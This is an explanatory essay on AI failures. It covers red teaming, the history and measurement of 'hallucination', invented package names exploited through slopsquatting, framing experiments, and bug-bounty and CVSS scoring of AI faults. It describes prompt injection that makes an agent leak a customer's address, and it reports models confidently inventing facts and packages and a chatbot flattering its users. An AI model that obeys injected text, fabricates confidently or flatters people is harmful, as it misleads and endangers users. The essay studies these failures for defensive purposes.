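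That comparison is based on publications, and companies may do more than they publish. Microsoft's AI red team did scan a system and exploit ordinary software in the video case. Still, the proposed exchange makes sense. Security teams would learn how models fail, and AI teams would get rules of engagement, better tools and a habit of telling everyone affected. Sinha and colleagues give an example in which that habit was missing. Researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

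Some people argue that AI needs its own reporting centres and bounty schemes, because security's procedures would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. One difference is that many weaknesses in models have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues reply that security has dealt with such problems before. Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general fix either, so the industry blocks the known attack methods and adds other layers of protection. They suggest recording an unfixable weakness as a class and each way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability. For the shop, the class would be the model's tendency to obey outside text, and the hidden message in case C would be one vulnerability in that class.

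The paper's main argument is that attackers don't care whether a weakness lies in the AI or in the software around it. This is true, and it settles the question for case C. It doesn't apply to case A, where there is no attacker to imitate, or to Microsoft's example of secretaries and bosses. Sinha and colleagues do include harms such as damage to mental health, and they recommend bringing in psychologists. But a team whose defining task is to think like an adversary has to make a separate effort to think like an ordinary customer, such as one asking about headphones.

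### The people who type the prompts

Gillespie and colleagues, all at Microsoft Research, find it more useful to compare red teaming a model to content moderation, the work of removing violent, hateful or sexual posts from social media. Both involve nearly the same categories of harm, and both raise the question of who decides what counts as harmful. Social media companies first relied on their own engineers, who often underestimated the abuse that women and minorities faced, and later sent much of the work to poorly protected contractors. Gillespie and colleagues warn that AI companies could repeat both mistakes. They also observe that people mostly use "red-teaming" as a verb, which makes it easy to forget that somebody has to do it.

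The work can be unpleasant in ways that moderation is not, because testers have to think up harmful material rather than review what other people have made. One tester quoted in the essay suggested the motto, "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Testers may spend the day writing as a harasser or a trafficker, and some may suffer moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own conscience.

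It is unclear how common such distress is. The essay is an argument without new data, and it says that little research exists. Ganguli and colleagues found through surveys and informal feedback that their crowdworkers enjoyed the task. The DEF CON organisers kept a therapist on call, and AI Village reports that none of the roughly 2,200 players asked for one. Gillespie and colleagues argue that people avoid therapists for many reasons, including stigma, so the lack of requests is poor evidence that nobody needed one. A single conference session is also weak evidence of how the work affects people who do it every day for a year.

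The military name probably does encourage people to picture a skilled hacker rather than a contractor with a quota, but developers have still learned from content moderation. Before Anthropic's crowdworkers started in 2022, the researchers interviewed moderation professionals. On the professionals' advice, the researchers warned workers about disturbing material and let them choose topics they could tolerate.

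## Why are false outputs called hallucinations, and does the name fit?

Most people now call an output like the invented refund rule in case A a hallucination, meaning a fluent output that is false or unsupported. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) explains that in psychiatry the word refers to a vivid perceptual experience without an external stimulus. Somebody who hears a voice in an empty room is hallucinating. Computer scientists borrowed the word in the 1980s, some for a mistake and others for something they wanted a program to do.

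### Misread texts and invented pixels

The oldest use of the term that *Why “Hallucination”?* (Pearson, 2024) examines is in a 1982 Cambridge dissertation, Tait's *Automatic summarising of English texts*. The dissertation presented a program that summarised short texts using stored predictions about what texts on a topic usually contain. Tait was unhappy with an earlier program, FRUMP, which sometimes identified a story it was looking for in a text about something else. For example, a program looking for earthquake reports might identify one in the sentence "The scandal shook Rome."

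Tait called this "the hallucination of matches", in a passage that Pearson quotes. He also objected that the program gave no sign of trouble with the text. He thought it "would probably be better if the system produced no analysis at all" and reported that it could not process the text.

In 1985 Eric Mjolsness used "hallucination" for a deliberate step in building a neural network to clean up images of fingerprints. He first got the network to produce clean, fingerprint-like patterns from random input.

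Baker and Kanade (2000), in *Hallucinating Faces*, did something similar for surveillance photographs. Their program could enlarge a picture of a face from 24 by 32 pixels to 96 by 128, 16 times as many. At each point it searched a collection of face photographs for the closest match at low resolution and used that match's fine detail as a guide. They wrote that the extra pixels were "in effect, hallucinated". The program did better than a standard enlargement method on faces but worse on a set of mostly outdoor scenes, because it had learned only what faces look like.

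Baker and Kanade acknowledged that the enlargement added no new information, but thought it would still help because someone asked to recognise the face would be "much more confident" after seeing the larger picture. When an assistant fills in a plausible refund rule, the main danger is that it also makes people more confident without giving them new information.

### From unfaithful text to false text

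In the 2010s, researchers who worked on text used "hallucination" mostly for errors. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material". For example, a German sentence about a late train might be translated into fluent English about a wedding. The researchers found such translations with a simple search and worried that they damage users' trust.

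Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, thought the word suitable because hallucinated text reads as fluently as any other and so is hard to spot, just as a psychological hallucination is hard to tell apart from a real perception. They defined hallucination as output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source the program was given.

Unfaithful text need not be false. In one example from Ji and colleagues, an article says that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary gives the year as 2021. This is an "intrinsic" hallucination because it contradicts the source. Another summary adds that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article never mentions. This is an "extrinsic" hallucination even if it is true. Ji and colleagues also count cases where a model reproduces a real person's phone number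 from its training data as hallucinations, because the number does not appear in the source.

People often use chatbots without giving them a source, so they check the answers against the facts instead. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) found that hardly any definitions of "hallucination" in this sense existed outside computer science before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. By the end of 2023, "hallucinate" was a word of the year, and Dictionary.com had reported a 46% rise in searches for it.

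Whether an answer counts as a hallucination can depend on whether the word has its older or newer meaning. Suppose a customer asks whether the shop opens on Sundays. The assistant says yes, which happens to be right, but the shop's instructions don't mention opening hours. The answer is a hallucination by the survey's definition, but most customers would call it correct.

### What researchers count

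Maleki and colleagues searched fourteen databases for work published between January 2013 and October 2023. Of 3,753 records, 333 defined hallucination for language models, but they did not agree on a definition. Even within machine translation, descriptions ranged from "fluent but inadequate" to "abnormal and unrelated". The collection is good evidence that definitions vary, but the summary of what they share is less reliable because the researchers used ChatGPT 3.5 to extract the key points.

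Other audits reached similar conclusions. Venkit and colleagues reviewed 103 papers on language processing and surveyed 171 practitioners in 2024. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, they found that definitions of "hallucination" had drifted, and that researchers defined it differently from how affected users experienced the problem. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, by Schmidtova, Calò and colleagues, examined 64 studies in which people judged the outputs and found large differences in definitions.

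The most recent audit, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, October 2026), examined 91 papers on text with "hallucination" in their titles, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and only 23% distinguished detecting it from estimating a model's uncertainty. The researchers also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors before telling them the study's hypotheses. Twenty-three said hallucination and uncertainty should be kept separate, but only four said their own work had done so.

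The 35% figure does not mean that the other papers had bad definitions. Kim and colleagues favour the "confident error" definition themselves, and someone who studies summaries may have good reason to look for unfaithful text instead. Twenty-four authors are also a small group. But whichever definition is best, it is striking that most of those authors did not do what they recommended.

The choice of measure can decide which model looks better. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web page that accompanies a research paper, gives results for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and gave no specific answer to the other 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and gave no specific answer to 1%. These figures yield at least three hallucination rates.

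| What counts as a hallucination | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Anything except a right answer, as a share of all questions | 78% | 76% |
| A wrong answer, as a share of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| A wrong answer, as a share of questions answered | 54% | 76% |

The newer model is slightly worse by the first measure but hallucinates about a third as often by the second. The second measure is useful to a shop that can pass unanswered questions to its staff, while the third measure is useful to a customer who has just received an answer and is deciding whether to believe it.

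Kim and colleagues also sort errors by whether rewording the question helps. They call an error a "semantic illusion" if some version of the question gets the right answer, and a "confabulation" if every version gets a confident wrong answer. The term "semantic illusion" comes from a puzzle in which people say that Moses took two animals of each kind on the ark, although they know it was Noah.

This distinction helped predict which errors could be repaired. In tests on two fairly small models, seven uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 4% of the confabulations. The shop could apply the same idea by asking its assistant about headphones in ten different ways. If some versions produce "fourteen days", better instructions may be enough. If none do, the assistant probably needs to be given the policy.

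Under these labels, though, an error counts as expressed uncertainty rather than a hallucination if the model never answers correctly but responds "I don't know" to one version of the question. When the researchers added an instruction encouraging the model to express uncertainty, the share of errors they labelled as hallucinations fell from 98% to 68%. A customer could therefore read a confident falsehood that does not count as a hallucination, because the model would have responded "I don't know" to a different wording of the question.

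### Does the metaphor fit?

Maleki and colleagues report two objections that Østergaard and a co-author raised in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. One is that an AI system has no sensory perceptions, so its errors cannot be perceptions without a stimulus. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues likewise say in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience", but they keep the word "hallucination".

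The metaphor fitted its earlier uses better. FRUMP read a text and reported something that wasn't in it. A program that describes a dog in a photograph of an empty field makes a similar mistake. But in case A, if the shop never gave its assistant the refund policy, the assistant had nothing to misread.

A technical term can be acceptable even if its metaphor fits poorly. Few people take "computer virus" literally, for example. The more serious complaint about "hallucination" is that the metaphor still misleads people. Pearson, drawing on Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu, argues that the word implies that a false output is an exception in a system that otherwise reports reality. This excuses the system's maker, because it treats the fault as a strange episode rather than a result of how the system works.

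The writer Naomi Klein goes further and says that the industry settled on the word while promoting its favourite myths about AI. Pearson found this explanation so satisfying that he suspected himself of confirmation bias and looked up the early papers. Those papers do not support the idea that somebody invented the word as marketing. Tait used it to criticise a program, and was as worried about undetectable errors as today's sceptics.

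Whatever its origin, "hallucination" may now serve as an excuse, but there is little evidence that it does. The word is unflattering to a product, and it has not removed legal responsibility. A tribunal held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot told a passenger. Companies would also have reasons to play down false answers under any other name.

The other objection from *Schizophrenia Bulletin* is that naming a machine's faults after a symptom of mental illness may undo some of the work to reduce the stigma patients face. No one seems to have measured this effect. A writer can easily avoid the risk by saying "false answer", which is also more informative in case A.

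### Confabulation, fabrication and bullshit

In its 2024 *Generative AI Profile*, a guide to managing the risks of systems that generate text and images, NIST uses "confabulation" for confidently stated but false content that may mislead people. Clinicians use the word for false accounts that fill gaps in memory, often after brain damage, without intending to deceive. The clinical term is closer than "hallucination" to what a language model does, because it refers to false statements rather than false perceptions.

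But confabulation is a medical symptom too, so the problem of stigma remains. The word's meaning has also begun to change. The confident claim about sixty days is a confabulation under NIST's definition, but under the narrower one that Kim and colleagues use, it counts only if rewording the question never produces the right answer or an admission of uncertainty.

"Fabrication" avoids the medical associations. Kim and colleagues cite a study of researchers' views in which about 40% preferred the term, and Maleki and colleagues recommend "fact fabrication". But people who fabricate data or evidence normally mean to deceive. The word also sounds wrong for an answer that is true but unsupported, like the one about Sunday opening.

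The bluntest proposal is "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used to mean speech by someone who does not care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who cares what the truth is because he wants to hide it. Bergstrom and Ogbunu prefer this word, and so do Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). Pearson likes it because it applies to everything a chatbot produces, since right and wrong answers come from the same process and all of them are generated to sound right. He points out that "hallucination" was equally broad in the work on faces, where it covered every added pixel, including the accurate ones.

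This is a useful reminder of how the text is produced, but the word can then no longer be used to count errors, because the rate would always be 100%. David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan criticised the proposal in a reply, *Cut the crap*. One difficulty is that Frankfurt was describing a speaker's attitude to the truth, so "bullshit" implies that the program has a state of mind, just as "hallucination" does.

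It is also doubtful that newer models are completely indifferent to truth. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activity can help predict whether its answer is right. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave about a third as many wrong answers as o4-mini while its share of right answers was only two percentage points lower, which it could not have achieved by declining questions at random.

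No single term can replace "hallucination" in every case. "False answer" and "unsupported answer" make it clear whether someone compared the output with the facts or with a source. "Hallucination" can remain a loose name for the whole subject, as long as anyone who reports a hallucination rate explains what they counted.

### Models that learn to guess

Kalai and colleagues explain these errors without referring to perception. A model first learns from a huge amount of text in which statements are not labeled true or false. It rarely makes spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, which birthdays do not. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage.

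The proof compares writing with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are true, and the other half come at random from *N* plausible falsehoods. The model accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/*N*. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2*N*) of the test. But a falsehood the model accepts makes up more than 1/*N* of what the model itself writes, which is over twice its share of the test. The result is roughly

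error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging.

A model that misjudges 10% of the statements would therefore write falsehoods at least 20% of the time. The full result subtracts two correction terms, which are small when falsehoods far outnumber truths and the model's probabilities are about right on average.

Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this because most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while saying "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

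Their remedy is to state a penalty in the instructions. The model should answer only if its confidence is above *t*, and while a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores an average of 0.8 − (0.2 × 9) = −1 point, so the model does better to say "I don't know", which scores zero.

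Penalizing wrong answers would also change the ranking on SimpleQA. With one point per correct answer and no penalty, o4-mini scores 24 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22. If each wrong answer deducted a point, o4-mini would score −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4, although o4-mini might have answered differently if its instructions had mentioned the penalty.

OpenAI concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. This is consistent with the proof, which applies to models that closely imitate their training text. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no factual errors, but it is little use to the shop's customers.

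If this account is right, the sixty-day rule is more like a student's guess in an exam than a hallucination. "Hallucination" suggests that the model has malfunctioned, whereas a model that guesses is doing what its training rewarded. Calling the error a guess also draws attention to the scoring, which people can change.

The exam comparison has limits, partly because some errors do not come from missing facts. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. A related model got it right by spelling the word out, so DeepSeek-V3 needed a better method rather than another fact. Under the comparison, much of the blame also falls on tests that the whole field uses, but OpenAI decides what to reward when it trains its own models. Its gpt-5-thinking-mini left 52% of questions unanswered, which suggests that a developer does not have to wait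 for the tests to change.

### When an invented package becomes real

A false answer can do more damage when it contains a command, such as a coding assistant's instruction to install one of the nonexistent packages that garak tests for. Programmers install packages by name from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. An attacker can register an invented name there, a trick security specialists call slopsquatting.

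Suppose that on Monday one of the shop's programmers asks a coding assistant for help with refunds and gets instructions to install a package that nobody has published. The installation fails, and she loses ten minutes. On Tuesday, an attacker who has been asking the assistant similar questions publishes a password-stealing package under that name. On Wednesday, a second programmer asks the same question and gets the same answer. This time the installation works, and the attacker's code runs on his computer.

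On Monday the assistant's answer was an error and a hazard, and by Wednesday it was a weakness that an adversary was using. It had also become less false, because the package now existed. A program that only looks up the name in the registry would catch the answer on Monday, while it was still harmless, but would miss it once it became dangerous. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, therefore follow the registry check with a second program that looks for suspicious features in the package's name and records.

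*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gives the newest rates of invented package names. Churilov gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each in April 2026 and checked the package names in their answers against the live registries in November. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented. Spracklen and colleagues had found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones in a 2024 set of models. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the 2026 group, did about as well as the commercial ones.

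Small models that people run on their own computers can invent packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 36% of the Python packages and 49% of the Rust packages it mentioned.

These rates depend on definitions too. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted some correct code as wrong, because a package can have one name for installation and another inside a program. Programmers install "opencv-python", for example, but write "import cv2". Fixing this and some smaller problems lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned but the lowest per question, largely because it gave no usable code for 32% of the questions.

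The wording of the question matters even more. Raj and Sahu found rates of 0 to 10% on routine requests to models run locally, and 40 to 73% on requests designed as bait. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a user with a deadline asks for help with a named npm package that does not exist, and 16 of 17 models answered as if it did. Another model attributed a nonexistent package to Microsoft, which gives a programmer less reason to check that it exists.

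Attackers do not seem to have made much use of invented package names yet. Churilov found that people registered 25 of 2,282 such names within about six months, and at least one of the packages carried malware. The study did not inspect most of the others, and defenders sometimes reserve names too. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

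All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registers one could reach users of all five. A list of invented names was accidentally public for six months, and registrations did not noticeably increase. But the comparison was small and could have reliably detected only an increase from about 1% to more than 10%.

Even if the assistant keeps inventing packages, the shop can protect the second programmer by allowing installations only from an approved list, and a registry can block an invented name before anyone registers it. Churilov sent the list of shared names to PyPI's security team, which replied that its rules still left 41 of them open to registration. npm was harder to reach because its security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports and its support site sent people to a bug bounty that did not suit the finding.

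## Do the words change which failures get fixed first?

Churilov's list of invented package names had no obvious place in npm's reporting system. Perhaps a "hallucination" does not sound like something a security team should handle. Or perhaps npm had nobody responsible for such names, and a different word would not have changed that. Critics of the borrowed words tend to assume that a name can influence decisions like these. Psychologists have tested that idea for years, mostly with stories about crime.

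### A beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city and half that it was a virus infecting the city, with the same crime figures in both versions. The students then suggested what the city should do. Of those who read about a beast, 74% mainly suggested enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The remaining students in both groups mainly suggested social reform, such as better schools.

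In a second experiment, the two reports differed by a single word, "beast" or "virus", and the shares were 71% and 54%. Hardly anyone thought the metaphor had influenced them. In the first experiment, only 3% named it as the most influential part of the report, and most named the crime figures.

The metaphor lost its effect when it was moved to the last sentence of the report. It also had no effect when people only thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people understand what comes after it. If so, the wording of a bug report's title should matter more than the wording near its end.

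In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) ran four experiments with the same story, adding a neutral version that called crime "a problem". They found no effect of the metaphor in any of them. The largest had 1,026 participants, and the researchers scored each person's top two policies from 0 (both reform) to 2 (both enforcement). The average was 1.05 when the story called crime a beast, 1.09 for a virus and 1.10 for a problem. In two of the experiments, people also gave their opinions before reading the story, and reading it made them favour enforcement more, whichever word it used.

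Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the five policies differently. Both teams had counted neighbourhood watch programmes as enforcement. An earlier group had rated these programmes 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), but a new group rated them 37 in 2014. Counting them as reform produced the expected effect in the largest of the four experiments, with a gap of about five percentage points.

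This is a reasonable correction, but it makes the result look fragile. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined that experiment with a new one and kept the old coding, the virus metaphor seemed to make people *more* keen on enforcement. Their best evidence comes from another new experiment that offered only police patrols and school reform, so the result didn't depend on how neighbourhood watches were coded. Of the people who read about a beast, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read about a virus. That 7.6-point gap is less than half the original gap, and the gap between Republicans and Democrats in the same experiment was 22 points.

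A German version of the study was inconclusive. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 people and reported that the effect had replicated. But the effect was statistically significant only when they left out the 30 people whose answers mixed reform and enforcement equally and used a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction.

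Detecting effects this small takes many people. If about half of readers choose enforcement, a researcher needs roughly 1,570 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. The largest experiment by Steen and colleagues had about 350 people for each word. It is good evidence against an effect as large as the one in 2011, but it can't rule out a five-point difference.

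The wider literature suggests that metaphors have some influence. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined 91 results from 34,783 people and found that metaphors in political messages shifted beliefs and attitudes. The effect was larger when a whole message followed the logic of a metaphor than when it only used metaphorical words. For example, an article about who is ahead in the polls follows the logic of a race even if it never uses the word.

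In case A, this suggests that replacing "error" with "attack" in a heading would matter less than writing the whole report as a story about an intruder. But forming political opinions is very different from deciding which software failures to fix, and people who sort bug reports for a living know much more about them than the participants knew about Addison.

### Names for AI and its errors

The name of a system can change what people think of it. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments, with 397 and 622 people, in which they described decision-making systems with terms such as "algorithm", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model". The choice of term affected how complex people thought a system was and how much they trusted it. The name may have less effect on a security team, which usually has a transcript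 as well, whereas in many such studies the name is nearly all that participants learn about the system.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used much longer texts, giving participants seven or eight pages of realistic articles about language models or recommendation systems. One version used humanlike wording, such as "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading. In one question, which is very close to case A, they said who was most responsible when a restaurant's chatbot gave a customer the wrong opening hours and the customer arrived to find the restaurant closed.

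The humanlike wording made little or no difference. Across both kinds of system, 12 of 13 measures favoured that conclusion, and the last was inconclusive. The researchers also gave 97 people articles about the dangers of AI. They became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, so one reading session can change some opinions. But even these alarming articles hardly changed how much responsibility people assigned to users and developers. Those judgments may just be hard to shift in one sitting. Hou and colleagues also point out that repeated exposure could have effects their experiment would miss.

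In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) come closer to describing one failure in two ways. They told 122 students about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommended a dangerous cold remedy. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the remedy. In the other, the program generated a recommendation for it, and the word "error" never appeared.

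On a scale from 1 to 100, the students rated the AI's responsibility at 50 on average in the first version and 49 in the second. They rated the company's at 72 and 69. Petersen and Almor then used a statistical model that accounted for each student's experience with AI. The results indicated that the first version led inexperienced students to blame the AI more, and that this version reduced blame for the company, although the simple averages for the company differ slightly in the opposite direction. Because the study had 122 students and the effect appears only in the model, the findings justify a bigger study but not a change in terminology.

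*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared reactions to a chatbot's factual errors, biased answers and hallucinations. About 18% of the responses to hallucinations expressed a loss of trust in the system, twice the share for factual errors. But the errors themselves differed, so their names may not explain any of the difference in trust.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that flatters its users. Among 2,610 people, a label that disclosed the flattery lowered trust slightly, by between a tenth and a fifth of a standard deviation, and had little effect on how far people followed the chatbot's advice. A shop should probably not rely on a warning about "hallucinations" to make customers check its refund rules.

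No one seems to have published an experiment, with security staff or anyone else, in which two groups see the same false answer, labeled a "hallucination" for one group and an "error" for the other, and are asked who should fix it and how soon. So there is very little direct evidence that names for AI failures change priorities.

### What bug bounties pay for

Words have a more visible effect when a company writes them into its rules. Outsiders learn from a bug bounty's scope which failures to report, which team will read their reports and whether they will be paid.

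When OpenAI opened a public bug bounty in April 2023, it excluded safety problems in its models, saying that these were not discrete bugs it could fix directly. Later that year, Google published a table of AI failures that its programme would and would not reward. It excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations in a user's own session, and noted that its AI products already had a separate channel for reporting such content. It included hidden prompt injections that change a victim's account or belongings, and injections into tools whose answers are used to make decisions about other users. When Google launched a bounty specifically for AI in October 2025, it again excluded jailbreaks and alignment issues.

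If the shop copied Google's table, it would pay nothing for case A, because the false refund rule appeared in the customer's own session. It would probably pay nothing for case B for the same reason, although the shop loses money. Case C would probably qualify because the hidden text harms another customer.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that can cause real harm but don't meet its definition of a security vulnerability. One category, which resembles case C, covers an attacker's text that takes over a victim's AI agent and makes it leak information or do something harmful, provided the behaviour can be reproduced at least half the time.

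The 50% rule saves work for the people who check reports. If an attack succeeds half the time, an employee who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work. But the rule could exclude dangerous attacks. The hidden instruction in case C might work only 2% of the time, and an attacker who sends it 35 times would have a better than even chance of getting an address. The attack qualifies only if the "behaviour" is the whole batch of 35 rather than one message. Counting the batch makes more sense for an agent that reads thousands of messages without supervision.

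The programme excludes jailbreaks in general, such as prompts that make a model use rude language or give out information that anyone could find with a search engine. But OpenAI pays for jailbreaks in a separate private programme on biological risks. In July 2026, it raised the reward for a "universal" jailbreak, one that defeats its predefined biosafety challenge, from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers have to apply, and those it accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement.

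One company therefore pays nothing for most jailbreaks and $50,000 for a certain kind. The word alone doesn't determine the reward.

### Scoring the shop's failures

Security teams also use severity scores to decide what to fix first. The most common system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), gives each vulnerability a score up to 10. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) lists scores from 0.1 to 3.9 as Low, 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, and 9.0 or above as Critical. Version 4 is the newest, but version 3 is still the most widely used.

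In CVSS 3.1, the basic score has two parts. The impact part measures damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *conf*) × (1 − *int*) × (1 − *avail*)]

Each of the three values is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. The exploitability part measures how easily an attacker can do the damage:

exploitability = 8.22 × *vector* × *complexity* × *privileges* × *interaction*

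These four values are higher when the attacker can work over a network, the attack is simple, the attacker needs no special permissions, and nobody else has to do anything. The score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. If the impact is zero, the whole score is zero. (A slightly different formula applies when an attack on one system damages another under separate control.)

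Suppose the shop rates case C as a simple network attack that needs no permissions but requires somebody to open the message, with a high loss of confidentiality. The impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. The exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62, or about 2.84. Their sum rounds up to 6.5, which is Medium.

Several of these ratings are debatable. For example, if the assistant reads messages automatically, no person has to open anything, and the score rises to 7.5, so the rater is in effect deciding whether the assistant counts as a user. The next table shows how much such choices matter.

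| Case and how the shop rates it | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| C, as above | 6.5 | Medium |
| C, but nobody has to open the message | 7.5 | High |
| C as above, but the attack counts as complex because it rarely works | 5.3 | Medium |
| C as above, but one leaked address counts as a low loss | 4.3 | Medium |
| A or B, with no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | 0 | None |
| A, with the false answer as a low loss of integrity and nobody else involved | 5.3 | Medium |

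This variation also occurs outside AI. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) notes that organisations interpret the criteria differently and can score the same vulnerability differently. The paper also prints the formula with an extra factor of 1.08, which belongs only in the version for damage that spreads to another system. That factor would raise the first rating of case C to 7.0 and change its label to High.

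Case A scores zero whether the customer loses £80 or £8,000.

A defender of CVSS could object that case A does damage integrity. The objection is serious because the CVSS 3.1 specification describes integrity in terms of whether information is trustworthy and true, and an invented sixty-day refund rule is neither.

But the specification covers information that an attacker can change by using a vulnerability. In case A the shop's real policy is still on file, unaltered, and nobody has tried to change it. The shop would also have to rate the difficulty of an attack, although the customer only asked about headphones. If the shop scored the failure anyway, any false answer could get 5.3. An invented founding date would score the same as an invented refund rule, so the score wouldn't help the shop decide which to fix first. Case B fits a little better because there is an attacker, but the shop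 would still have to treat a false promise as damaged data.

### Scores for harm

Khlaaf criticised the use of security scores for harm more generally. Some researchers had proposed AI bug bounties that would rank harms with DREAD, which rates a threat by its damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Khlaaf objected that such scores are subjective and have little academic rigour. They also rate individual vulnerabilities, while many harms come from the design of a whole system.

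Khlaaf recommended starting with a description of where the system will operate, which self-driving car engineers call an operational design domain. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on a city street in the rain. The shop's description would include who talks to the assistant, what it can look up and whether it can promise money. The shop would then list the hazards in that setting and estimate the risk of each.

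This method can reverse the CVSS order. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a hidden instruction, 2% of these work, and each leak costs £5,000. The expected loss from case C is then 0.1 pence per conversation, compared with 1.6 pence for case A in the earlier example. The shop should therefore fix the refund answers first, although their CVSS score is zero.

But an adversary can change the probability. If criminals learn about the trick and put it in one conversation in 1,000, the expected loss from case C rises to 10 pence. Security specialists therefore have good reason to ask how easy an attack would be instead of how often it has happened. With Khlaaf's method, somebody still has to guess what attackers will do.

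Some researchers have tried to build scores specifically for AI. *CORTEX* (2025) proposes a composite risk score, partly because CVSS has no adjustments for risks specific to AI and doesn't cover a system's whole life cycle. The paper also cites work suggesting that CVSS is poorly suited to AI systems whose weaknesses change as their behaviour drifts. OWASP has a project to develop its own score, and Microsoft already grades prompt injections by whether an attacker can reach another user's data.

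More factors could help if they cover something CVSS misses, such as how often a model gives a false answer or how much people rely on it. But they won't make the result objective if nobody can measure those things. The shop would learn more by asking its assistant about refunds 5,000 times than by adding a multiplier to a formula.

### Do the words follow the sorting?

Perhaps companies first decide which reports they can handle and then choose words to describe the decision. If so, renaming a failure would achieve little, because the same people would still lack the time, money or tools to fix it.

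OpenAI's rules support this explanation because they take into account what a team can fix and which team is responsible. In 2023 the company excluded model safety problems because it couldn't fix them one at a time. Its 2026 safety programme will consider failures outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". OpenAI also moves reports between its safety and security programmes according to "scope and ownership".

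The two policies on jailbreaks also make practical sense. A universal jailbreak for dangerous biology could contribute to enormous harm, and OpenAI can check one against a fixed challenge. A prompt that makes a chatbot swear does little harm and has endless variations, so paying for them would soon become expensive. If a tenth of the roughly 17,500 conversations at the 2023 DEF CON contest had earned $200 each, the total would have been about $350,000, and many of the reports would have described the same weakness.

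A failure can also get plenty of attention without a bounty. OpenAI doesn't need outside reports to know that its models make things up. The sharp drop in wrong answers between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini came from how the company built its models, so it was addressing hallucinations even though it left them out of a bounty.

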